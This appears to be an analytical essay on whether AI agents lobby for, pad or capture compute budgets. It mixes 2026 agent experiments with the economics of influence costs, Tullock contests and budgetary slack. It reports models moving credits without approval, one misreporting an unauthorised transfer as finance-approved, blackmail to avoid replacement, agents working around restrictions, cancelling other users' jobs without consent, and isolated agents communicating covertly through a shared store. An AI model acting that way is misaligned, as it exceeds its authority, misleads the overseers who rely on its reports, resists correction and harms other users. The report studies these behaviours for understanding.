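In the blocked version of the credits task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, both scaled down services and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall, explained that finance had to approve a transfer, and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 moved the 500 credits from the other team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. The credits paid for the services of the team GLM-5.1 was helping, so the model was serving something like a sponsor and gained no compute for itself.

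These shortcuts bypass the allocator, so they are closer to theft than to capture. A few models then misreported what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as finance-approved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such a mismatch doesn't prove deliberate deception, but a manager who relied on that report would be misinformed about the budget.

If rewarding a model for finishing tasks gave it a general tendency to seek resources, more of that training might strengthen the tendency. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released versions saved throughout its training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics and code. The study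 gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of the model. The prompts tempt the model to evade shutdown, run copies of itself or hide unwanted behaviour, among other things, and a second AI model judged whether each answer contained such reasoning.

The share of answers that did rose from 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning to 46% early in the reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. A preliminary comparison on a larger model from the same family also showed a fall, from 36% to 22%. The peak is less certain than the decline because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. None of the prompts was about asking for a budget, but the results still count against the idea that each round of reward for correct answers makes a model more inclined to seek compute.

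### Threats of replacement

The best-known experiments on self-interested agents test how an agent responds to being replaced. Replacing an agent also affects its compute, so these experiments bear on whether agents try to keep compute rather than gain more. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 tests, set in fictional companies, in which models from across the AI industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down.

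Lynch reported that a conflict between the agent's goals and the developers' goals was enough to cause such behaviour, and so was a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. The forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Lynch as saying that it took hundreds of attempts at the prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, and that the same prompts then worked on every other frontier model. This suggests that the behaviour was hard to find but not specific to one model. One commenter in the discussion objects that the results hold only under very extreme conditions, where the AI has no other options.

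Later work confirms the behaviour and shows that it depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. *From 8B to Frontier* ran the blackmail scenario on 22 models and classified about 7,000 responses. Permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%, about as high as in frontier models. Whoever writes an agent's instructions therefore has a great deal of control over its behaviour, and for a budget request that is likely to be someone on the sponsor's staff.

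The published rates may also miss some cases. *Prism*, a system that uses AI agents to study tests of AI models, found that small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking a trusted ally to do it. The test's automatic scoring counted blackmail only when the model mentioned its leverage in an email to the victim.

Anthropic reported that training on a small set of chats, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, cut the rate of agentic misalignment in this test to zero. The chats involved no tools and did not resemble the test, so the model was probably not just memorising the right answer. But other failures remain in frontier models acting as autonomous agents. Lynch and colleagues describe four: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers.

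The blackmail experiments have limited relevance to budgets. They show that a model can use what it reads in company email as leverage when the scenario supplies both a threat and a victim. An ordinary quarterly review usually leaves an agent with a somewhat larger or smaller budget, and the agent can exaggerate its results without a secret to exploit or an opponent to use it against. The experiments did not measure how often agents do that.

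Reports of agents' behavior outside such scenarios in 2026 mostly describe agents that carried on when they should have stopped. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) mentions other cases in which agents held shared resources for too long or killed another workload to free one. It also describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments. The agents in these cases competed and coordinated over resources, but they dealt with machines and each other, and no manager approved a larger budget as a result.

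### Agents that share a limited supply

Two studies from autumn 2026 found that groups of agents sharing a fixed supply of compute did badly for reasons other than every agent pushing for more. If that had been the cause, the agents should have competed for the compute until none was left.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and chose between two simulated servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still showed it as down. Server B was working and could finish two jobs per round.

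In one test, 12 agents still had jobs to finish, and server B was their only known option. They had little to lose by trying server A, since B was going to turn most of them away anyway. In 1,152 decisions by two models, no agent tried server A unless the instructions explained that it might recover. An agent seeking more capacity would presumably have tried it. Adding a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report raised the share of agents trying server A to 58% for one model and 99% for the other.

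The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful job on server A. Nine jobs remained, and the servers could finish eight, six on A and two on B. In four of the five models, agents with identical instructions made almost identical choices and sent nearly every request to A, so about six jobs got done and B stood idle. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, varied more in their choices, but they sent too many requests to B and finished fewer than five jobs on average. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to about 7.4 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and for Gemini but had little effect on two other models. These groups left capacity unused even though every agent was trying to get its own job done, so unused capacity is not evidence that agents are restrained in seeking compute.

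*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies a setting closer to a company budget. In its main environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent that manages a queue of jobs, and all the jobs draw on one overnight supply of tokens. In one scenario, requests total 288 million tokens against a budget of 100 million. One user's jobs provide evidence for an executive review on Monday, while another's need 90 million tokens and could easily wait until Friday. Jobs start automatically, so if the agents do nothing, whichever jobs are running use up the budget.

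The researchers scored each group by the value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the best possible result. When each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, groups running Claude Opus 5 scored 30% and groups running Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12%. Without messages, those scores fell to 7% and 2%. A single agent serving all the users scored 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.

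Much of the problem was inaction. In groups of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents did something at least once, but in groups of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Lower participation, late starts and tokens used on jobs that never finished were all associated with lower scores. An agent trying to secure resources for its user would be unlikely to do nothing all night.

The system let any agent cancel anyone's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. This is the clearest evidence in either study of agents displacing other users' jobs, though another AI model decided what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

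This interference is also weaker evidence of self-seeking than it looks. Runs with it usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which suggests that at least some of the cancelled jobs were worth less than those that replaced them. An informed, independent allocator might have cancelled the same jobs. Users had also asked the agents to get particular jobs done, so the agents' conduct fits the sponsor's route better than a wish for compute of their own.

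Ezaki and colleagues improved results by giving agents something different to act on, but the agents in *Worse Together* already had different users and jobs and still did worse than a single agent. In both studies, most of the loss came from poor coordination. If a group of agents spends a compute budget badly, a finance team can't conclude from the waste that any of them was trying to get more compute.

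### Negotiating for machine time

No known experiment has let an agent lobby a company's allocator for its own compute. *SCARCE* comes closest, because its agents argue, bid and send private messages to get time on a shared machine. But they have to persuade each other, and no one in the experiment acts as a finance committee.

Five agents each rebuild a computer program from its finished version and its documentation. They can't see the original code, so they must run the program to learn what it does, and only one agent can use the machine at a time. In the basic set-up, each agent has 1,000 credits and a 25-minute deadline. Before each turn on the machine, an agent states its bid, the place in the queue it wants and the time it needs, and gives reasons. Agents can then message each other privately, and all of them vote on the order. The experimenters limit the time each request can claim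 and tell the agents to order requests mainly by bid.

Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 records of such work by eight models. Recent frontier models went well beyond bidding. Claude Opus 5 appealed to reputation or acted to protect it in 30% of negotiation rounds, and traded favours in 19%. GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of rounds. Older and lighter models did almost none of this. In a few rounds, coalitions shut out agents with equally good claims. In 8% of rounds, Opus 5 made statements that others couldn't check, and GLM-5.3 did so in 13%.

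Current agents can negotiate for compute, and newer ones do it in more elaborate ways. The experiment doesn't show that they would do this unprompted, because the task was impossible without machine time and the set-up required them to negotiate for it.

The agents' behaviour near a deadline is better evidence of their motives. In the first two of four tasks, GLM-5.3 agents that were short of time bid more than those with time to spare (101 credits against 46, then 131 against 39). In the third task, the agents short of time bid less (70 credits against 225) and asked for about half as much machine time. Kumar and colleagues think the agents had become better at judging when a task could no longer be finished, and so competed less for compute. An agent that valued compute for its own sake, or wanted a reserve for later, would have less reason to do that.

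In another set of runs, one agent started with 500 more credits than the others. With GLM-5.3, this agent spent heavily at first, whereas an agent trying to build up resources might have saved the extra credits. It won first place in the queue in 45% of rounds while it had most of its credits left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. The early advantage lasted longer with some other models.

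GLM-5.3 agents traded favours, formed coalitions and guarded their reputations only when they remembered earlier rounds. Company budgets are set every quarter, so an agent that keeps records from one quarter to the next would also face repeated rounds and remember earlier ones.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a real workload, access to company email, and an allocator with several competing requests and a known best division of the money. They could then compare the agent's reports in two versions of the same decision, one in which the extra compute goes to the agent and one in which it goes to a rival that does the same work equally well. If the agent described the evidence more favourably in the first version, even when its sponsor had nothing to gain, that would support the first premise in a way that none of these experiments can.

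## Lobbying inside companies

Since the 1980s, economists have studied why people lobby inside companies. They use the term influence activity for effort spent on changing an allocator's decision instead of on productive work. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), call the resulting losses influence costs. A manager may spend a week polishing a proposal instead of running a department, and headquarters may make a worse decision because the proposal misled it. Rules against lobbying have a drawback too, since keeping interested staff away from the budget committee deprives it of what they know.

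In an earlier essay, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) explain lobbying as rational self-interest, without assuming that anyone is foolish or corrupt. Lobbying arises when the only people with the information an organisation needs also have a stake in its decision.

### Why authority attracts lobbying

Milgrom and Roberts argue that, in practice, headquarters can't leave its units alone and step in only when that helps the company. The authority to make useful changes also allows harmful ones, and a change that harms the company can greatly benefit one department. That department will work to bring the change about, and others will work to stop it.

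Employees care about these decisions because their contracts rarely compensate them if a reorganisation makes their jobs worse, and changing jobs is hard. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) concludes that employees in this position will waste time trying to sway any manager who has discretion.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Every department has a reason to lobby if a committee divides a reserved block of processors as it sees fit, but not if departments buy tokens at a posted price from budgets that nobody can change. Under metered usage, the person to persuade is whoever sets the limits, such as the manager at Uber who approves a higher spending tier.

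IBM's personal computer division shows how much time internal lobbying can take. After IBM reduced the division's independence in 1984, the division's head regularly spent several days a week in Armonk, New York, dealing with internal politics and seeking approvals, according to *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013).

Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid large bonuses to key people. A Tenneco executive said the company had to "ensure internal equity", and within a year Houston had lost 34% of its management and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect either that Tenneco didn't believe Houston's warnings about cutting pay, or that employees in other divisions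 wanted the same bonuses. They can't tell which, so the case is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

### Why allocators keep listening

An allocator can't stop lobbying by promising to ignore it, because the promise isn't credible. Suppose a committee announces in January that compute allocations are final for the year. In March, the support department shows that idle processors could clear its agent's long queue. Refusing would cost the company money, so the committee reopens the allocation, and every other department learns that it can get the same treatment if it makes a good enough case.

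The allocator often has no other source of information either. If it knows what each department wants and the facts are simple, it can sometimes infer the truth from a biased report. Milgrom and Roberts give the US Congress as a case where this fails. Requests for military spending mix rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for security, and Congress can't separate them. Even if it could identify the bias, it wouldn't know what facts the military had. Similarly, a finance committee may suspect that an agent's forecast of nine calls per reply is too high without knowing what the trial found.

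### Lobbying that changes no decision

Lobbying can waste effort even when it fools nobody. In Powell's model, the decision-maker sees evidence that the lobbyist can shift:

evidence = truth + influence + noise

The decision-maker expects departments to try to influence the decision, and subtracts the effect they are likely to have. Suppose any department can make its project's success rate look two percentage points higher with a week's work. A department with a true rate of 70% reports 72%, which the decision-maker correctly reads as 70%. If the department skipped the work and reported 70%, the decision-maker would read it as 68%, so every department keeps doing the work.

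Powell also derives how much influence a manager will attempt:

influence = N × α × Δ × φ

Here N is the number of decisions the manager cares about but doesn't control, α is how much the manager cares, and Δ is how far the manager's preferred decision is from the decision-maker's. The last term, φ, is the weight the decision-maker puts on the evidence. It is larger when the evidence is precise and when the decision-maker knew little beforehand. An allocator who studies the evidence therefore attracts more lobbying than one who repeats last year's budget. New AI projects are likely to attract a lot of lobbying because companies have few earlier results to compare them with.

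In this model, lobbying takes up managers' time. They give up their least important work first, so each further hour of lobbying displaces work that is more valuable to the company, and this limits how much they lobby.

### Units facing decline

Lobbying should be heaviest where people have most to lose. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) concludes that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in firms with several units. A little more money from headquarters hardly affects anyone's job in a growing unit, but it may determine who stays in a shrinking one. Managers of a failing unit can also ask for a share of the other units' profits, an option that managers of a failing independent firm don't have. Meyer and colleagues use these influence costs to explain why firms tend to sell units that perform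 badly.

For AI budgets, the theory predicts that sponsors will lobby harder when their agent faces replacement than when it is likely to get a 5% increase. A committee may therefore receive its most polished reports about the agents that deliver the least. The blackmail experiments don't test this prediction, which is about sponsors.

### A contest over a shared pool

An agent can write another memo for a few cents and without losing a morning of other work. A simple hypothetical contest shows what this could change.

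A committee has a pool R of $100,000 to divide between departments A and B. Their projects are equally good, so an informed, independent allocator would give each half. Instead, the committee gives each department a share of the money equal to its share of the messages. If A sends x messages at a cost of a each, and B sends y at a cost of b each, then:

A's gain = R × x / (x + y) − a × x

B's gain = R × y / (x + y) − b × y

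Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who also helped found the theory of rent-seeking, or spending effort to win a transfer instead of to produce something. Each department adds messages until one more would cost as much as it brings in. For A, that happens when R × y / (x + y)² = a, and for B when R × x / (x + y)² = b. Dividing the first equation by the second gives y / x = a / b, so the department with cheaper messages sends proportionally more of them. It follows that:

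B's share = a / (a + b)

total spent on lobbying = R × 2ab / (a + b)²

If staff write for both departments and each message costs $100 of their time, each side sends 250 messages and gets half the pool. Together they spend $50,000, or 0.5R, and end up with the same split as if neither had written.

Suppose B uses an agent that writes messages at one ninth of the cost. B sends 810 messages, A cuts back to 90, and B gets 90% of the pool. Each side spends only $9,000, so lobbying uses up 0.18R. A finance team that tracked the cost of lobbying would see it fall by 64%, even though B received $40,000 more than its project deserved. That $40,000 is capture if the agent itself chose to send the messages, but not if the department head ordered the campaign, because the head was then lobbying with a cheaper tool.

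Departments can also differ in how much they want the money. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a contestant's strength from its motivation. If B had no agent but valued each dollar nine times as much as A did, it would also win 90% of the pool. But it would spend $81,000 of staff time to do so, and somebody would probably notice.

The table extends the example to other costs and other ways of counting messages.

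| Who writes, and how the committee counts | B's share | Spent on lobbying | A's messages | B's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write for both | 50% | $50,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Agent writes for B at 1/9 of the cost | 90% | $18,000 | 90 | 810 |
| Agent writes for B at 1/99 of the cost | 99% | $1,980 | 10 | 980 |
| Agents write for both at 1/9 of the cost | 50% | $50,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Agent for B at 1/9; committee uses the square root of each count | 75% | $18,750 | 94 | 844 |
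| Agent for B at 1/9; committee counts nine of its messages as one | 50% | $50,000 | 250 | 2,250 |
| Committee ignores volume | 50% | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving both departments an agent restores the equal split but saves nothing, because each side sends nine times as many messages. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of models in which people spend resources to show their quality. If signaling takes fewer resources for everyone, the wasted share of the benefit stays the same. Waste increases with the number of competitors. In a classic Tullock contest with N equal sides, the wasted share is (N − 1) / N, so five departments would use up 80% of the pool.

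The distortion in the example comes entirely from assuming that volume sways the committee. Few committees count memos, but volume can stand for anything that takes effort and helps a request, such as extra analyses or quick, tailored answers to members' questions. If the committee ignores all of this, neither department has a reason to lobby. If it partly discounts volume by using the square root of each count, B still gets 75%. If it counts nine of the agent's messages as one, the split is fair again, but lobbying costs return to $50,000 because A's staff can compete. To apply that discount, the committee would also need to know which messages the agent wrote and how little they cost.

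Cheaper lobbying can increase visible waste. In Powell's model, a lobbyist whose costs fall to one ninth attempts nine times as much influence and spends nine times as much overall. The department that used to inflate its reported success rate by two points would now inflate it by 18. A committee that still subtracted two would read a true 70% as 86%, and would overrate the project to the extent that it relied on the report. Once the committee learned to subtract 18, its decisions would be sound again, but the company would be spending more on lobbying that changed nothing. On this view, decisions are most distorted while allocators still discount agents' reports only as much as they would human ones.

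The effort behind a proposal can also inform the committee, because a manager with a strong project may find it easier to make a convincing case than one with a weak project. Frankel and Kartik's formula for the wasted share of the benefit is β / (β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how much more easily better candidates can signal. With both at 1, half the benefit is lost. If agents made it almost as easy to argue for a bad project as for a good one, σ might fall to 0.25, and the loss would rise to 80%. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026), which models a planner dividing scarce resources among applicants, likewise assumes that applicants give something up when they inflate a signal. Without that sacrifice, every request could look equally strong, and the committee would learn nothing from reading them.

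In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running Google's Gemini Pro played a version of this contest, bidding for shares of a resource. When each agent was instructed to maximise its gain in the current round, the agents settled on the bids that the theory predicts. In an example with two agents and a resource worth 2, those bids were 0.5 each, or half the resource's value in total.

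From other instructions, the agents learned that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would save money. They then lowered their bids, in one round to 0.1 and 0.2. Models can therefore cooperate to limit waste, but the instructions had nearly spelled out the strategy. When there were more agents and each saw only the total of the others' bids, they didn't get close to the best joint result. Departments in a company may be in a similar position, since they rarely see each other's memos to finance.

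### Who gains from an agent's lobbying

One objection to applying this theory to agents is that they have no career or salary to lobby for. The employees in Milgrom and Roberts' theory want promotions, bonuses and secure jobs, and a support agent gets none of these if its budget doubles. An agent with no stake in the decision might even reduce influence costs, for example by reporting the trial's failure rate when an ambitious manager would leave it out.

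The agent's sponsor, however, does have a career, and usually writes or approves the agent's instructions. In Powell's formula, the sponsor supplies the stakes and the disagreement with headquarters, so the agent doesn't need goals of its own. The agent removes the limit that the sponsor's time used to put on lobbying. A department head who could once write two careful memos a quarter can now have an agent answer every question from finance within a minute, with a new analysis each time.

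The reply explains why lobbying might increase, but it only partly supports the capture argument, because when a sponsor directs an agent's lobbying, the influence belongs to the sponsor rather than the agent. If sponsors supervise their agents' reports less closely, the agents will more often decide for themselves what to include.

### AI systems as principal-agent problems

Economists treat lobbying inside companies as one form of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to someone who may want something different and who knows or does things the principal can't see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems in which a supervisor, either a person or a model, assigns subtasks to AI agents.

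Principal-agent problems can involve hidden information or hidden action. An agent would be using hidden information if it overstated its reliability to win a compute budget, and taking hidden action if it won the budget and then spent it on needless helper agents.

There is a strong case that agents have information their supervisors lack. Each agent works with documents and intermediate results that the supervisor doesn't automatically see. Nobody can reliably read an agent's reasoning from its parameters, and its explanation of a decision may not match how it reached it. Checking every step could take longer than doing the work, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that companies adopting a ready-made model can't tell how well aligned it is without further information. All of this holds even if the agent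 has no motive to hide anything, so it supports the premise that whoever allocates compute and budget depends on what agents tell them.

The analogy is weaker on motives. Rauba and colleagues base their claim that agents develop goals of their own largely on simulations, including the tests in which models faced replacement. They also argue that models often fit the description of a maximiser better than people do, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model doesn't necessarily pursue the objective it was trained on. The agent in the Ramp study never asked for more tokens, so it did not behave like a competent maximiser.

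*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of motives, describing an AI adviser's misalignment as embedded in patterns from its training data and "neither strategic nor correctable through reputational incentives". An agent with this kind of bias could still mislead a committee, but it wouldn't respond to rewards and penalties as an employee would.

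Some evidence suggests that models respond to the rules of an allocation. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents reported their preferences to a system that matched them with partners. They mostly told the truth under two rules that don't reward lying. Under a third, the Boston mechanism, some often misreported and had a high chance of a match at least as good as they would have got by telling the truth. They were less skilled under a fourth rule, where misreporting often left them worse off.

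Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that it isn't clear what a contract with an AI agent would be. They illustrate the standard solution, a bonus for results, with a gold miner whose effort the employer can't observe. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the employer expects to make $1,000. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner works hard and the employer expects to make about $1,433. There is no obvious equivalent of that bonus for an AI agent.

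In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes using compute, authority and budget as the equivalent of pay for agents that persist over time, without claiming that the agents want anything. In 240 runs with two models, incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources the models received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This doesn't show that agents respond to incentives, because extra compute can help a model on hard tasks whether or not it does.

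Su also says that agents in current products don't earn or lose resources based on their performance. A company that tied agents' resources to their performance could give them a reason to lobby that they now lack. In Su's model, an agent that receives a bonus for success does best by always reporting that it succeeded if nobody checks its results.

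## Budget padding

A department can also influence its budget by padding its request, which means asking for more than it expects to need. Accountants call the excess budgetary slack. Suppose the customer-support agent requests $21,600 a month, enough for nine calls per reply, and then uses $14,400. If its working records show that it expected six calls, it padded the request, but if they show that it expected nine, it made an honest error. It may also have expected six but requested enough for nine because it saw a real chance of needing them. The extra $7,200 is then a prudent reserve, provided the agent explains this in the request so the allocator can decide whether the protection is worth the money.

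The right size for a reserve depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If each dollar of shortfall costs the company s, and each dollar of unused budget costs it h, an honest request should cover the actual need with this probability:

s / (s + h)

If running short is nine times as bad as having money left over, the request should cover spending in 90% of months. A requester who follows this rule will underspend in those months without padding the request.

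Agents get less done when they run short of tokens. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had agents repair small faulty programs with and without an enforced limit of about 1,500 tokens. In the main comparison, agents repaired 73.5% of the programs without the limit and 53.5% with it. Without the limit they also used 16 times as many tokens per run, partly because a quarter of the runs continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000. Each additional repair took about 47,000 tokens, compared with about 1,200 for a repair made under the limit. At $3 per million tokens, that is 14 cents, so even this inefficient use of extra budget would be worth paying for if the program mattered to the company.

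### Why headquarters accepts some slack

Companies often give some projects more money than they need while refusing others that would pay for themselves. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) shows that even headquarters' best budget rule can lead to both results if requesters know things that headquarters doesn't.

In a simple case, a project is worth 100 to headquarters, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the requester knows the cost, and they keep whatever part of the grant the project doesn't need. If headquarters agreed to pay whatever cost the requester reported, the requester would always report 100. If it offered a choice of grants for the same project, the requester would always choose the largest. So headquarters does best to offer a single grant, g, which the requester can accept or decline.

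The requester accepts if the cost is g or less, which has a probability of g / 100, and headquarters then gains 100 − g. Its expected gain is:

(100 − g) × g / 100

This is highest when g is 50, which gives headquarters 25. Half the time the cost is below 50 and the requester keeps 25 on average, so the expected slack is 12.5. The other half of the time the requester turns down the grant, and the company loses a project that would have gained it 25 on average, so the expected loss is also 12.5. Headquarters would gain 50 on average if it knew the cost, so the requester's private information halves its expected gain.

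| Grant | Headquarters' gain | Slack | Value of projects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 28.1 |

If headquarters paid 60 for a project that costs 60 and is worth 100, everyone with a cheaper project would claim to need 60 too. Headquarters therefore refuses, even though the refusal looks foolish afterwards. This rule has the same effect as setting the hurdle rate, the minimum return a project must show to get funding, above the company's cost of capital.

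Headquarters also has to stick to its offer. When a requester turns down 50, headquarters learns that the cost is above 50 and would now do best to offer 75. A requester with a cost of 20 who expects this will also turn down the first offer. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) doubt that companies commit in advance to how they will ration money at every future date (*Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*), so this problem is probably common.

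Better information helps more than a tougher offer. If an engineer can establish from the records of similar agents that the cost is between 40 and 60, headquarters can offer 60 and fund the project every time. It then gains 40, and slack averages 10.

This kind of slack isn't necessarily capture. Headquarters offers 50 before the requester says anything, so a requester with a cost of 20 gets 30 too much without influencing the decision. An agent could capture money by changing what headquarters believes about the range of possible costs. If the agent persuaded headquarters that the cost was between 50 and 100, the best offer would rise to 75.

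Some slack may even be useful. Arya and colleagues mention the chance discovery of Post-it Notes at 3M, a much-cited example of innovation from spare resources. In their own model, a manager searches harder for a good project in the hope of keeping some slack. That second benefit depends on the requester wanting the slack, so it applies more clearly to a sponsor than to an agent.

### Twenty business units over five years

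Companies don't publish their internal budgets, so detailed evidence on padding is rare. For *Opening the Black Box* (2010), Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner obtained the records of a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and compared planned and actual investment at its 20 business units from 2002 to 2006.

Unit heads spent most of each year negotiating their budgets. They agreed a three-year outlook between January and April, then a one-year plan between June and November. Even with an approved budget, they needed a second approval for any project above a certain size, and had to calculate its expected return. Headquarters decided these approvals more quickly and less formally than the budgets, which left more room for favours.

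The units invested less than their approved budgets nearly 85% of the time. Glaser and colleagues conclude that managers systematically built slack into their requests. Underspending alone doesn't prove this. By the reserve formula, a manager who thought running short was nearly six times as bad as having money left over would underspend 85% of the time even with an honest request. The units also overestimated their sales, so some managers may have planned for business that never came. But their forecasts of sales growth were about right, which weakens that explanation.

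More revealing evidence comes from eight occasions when headquarters received a large sum from selling its stakes in other companies, most of them in unrelated businesses. The average windfall was about two and a half times the conglomerate's annual capital spending. The units hadn't planned for this money, and the company hadn't been short of cash before it arrived. In quarters with a windfall, investment rose by about 40% on average across all the units, but the more powerful managers raised their investment by about 40% more than their peers did.

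Glaser and colleagues measured managers' power with six indices, based on factors such as years at the company, similarity to the chief executive and networking efforts. All six showed the same pattern, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the units' investment opportunities. They also found evidence against two innocent explanations, that the powerful managers were more able or that headquarters had put them in charge of the most promising units. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), also reports that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units later had lower performance and productivity, which makes it hard to see the extra money as a reward for good judgement.

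Padding was not significantly linked to managers' power. Managers throughout the company underspent their budgets, but the powerful ones were better at spending their spare budget once cash was available. The study covers only one company, and its managers had careers to advance. Still, a padded token allowance might similarly help an agent's sponsor justify extra spending when headquarters had money to spare, though it would be of little use in a tight quarter.

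### What makes people pad more

Laboratory experiments can separate padding from honest error because the researchers know the true cost. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (Church, Kuang and Liu, 2019), 81 students played managers who asked headquarters for money to buy steel. The students knew the actual cost each time, but headquarters knew only that it was between $1,000 and $1,500, and always paid the amount requested. The students kept 10% of any excess. The researchers scored their honesty from 0, for requesting the full $1,500, to 1, for requesting the actual cost.

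Students who made their requests in dollars and took their share in cash scored 0.07 on average. Those who made them in pounds of steel scored 0.26, even though they knew headquarters would pay exactly $1 per pound. This was the most honest group, and it still claimed about three quarters of the available slack. When students received their share as tokens to exchange for cash in another room, the average was 0.12 with either unit. Church and colleagues argue that thinking in dollars draws attention to self-interest, while an indirect reward makes a false report easier to justify.

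A sponsor whose whole team gains from a larger agent budget is closer to the managers in an earlier experiment by Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), who reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the slack. In *The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty* (2021), by contrast, people with private information created the least slack when they were under pressure to account for it.

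People who pad budgets don't necessarily think it is acceptable. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens found that participants whose pay scheme encouraged slack built a lot of it into their budgets, but on average later judged significant slack to be unethical. Conscience limits padding a little, but money easily outweighs it. An agent's honesty depends on its training and instructions, so these experiments can't show whether it would pad more or less than a person.

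### Agents' requests and forecasts

In the closest experiment on agents, from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a simulated server with 20 units of compute per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If requests totaled more than 20, the server cut everyone's share so steeply that five requests for 8 would leave each agent with only 2. An agent could still gain by asking for too much if the others held back. If four agents asked for 4 each and the fifth asked for 8, the fifth would get about 5.6 and the others about 2.8 each.

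The agents asked for too much in total under all three versions of their instructions, including one that ranked avoiding the cuts above their own results. The experiment was small, with three runs of five rounds for each version. It also didn't test padding in the strict sense. More compute always raised an agent's score, so each agent could have used everything it requested. The agents also had no costs that only they knew and could exaggerate.

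An agent must have some idea of what an ordinary task needs before it can pad its request. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested this with eight models on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test set that Ramp also used. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026) attributes the work to Microsoft Research, but most of the researchers are at universities, including Michigan and Stanford, and only one lists a Microsoft affiliation, which is Microsoft AI.

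Each model worked on each bug four times. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same bug, although on average the longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, and the extra tokens did little to raise their success rate.

The researchers also had the agents estimate their own usage in advance. The agents could inspect the code and run commands, but had to produce an estimate instead of a repair. The correlation between estimated and actual usage never exceeded 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. All eight models tended to underestimate.

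A human reviewer would struggle to correct these estimates. Experts judged how long a developer would need for each bug, and 6.7% of the bugs they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug they put at over an hour. A finance analyst therefore can't dismiss a high estimate just because the task looks easy.

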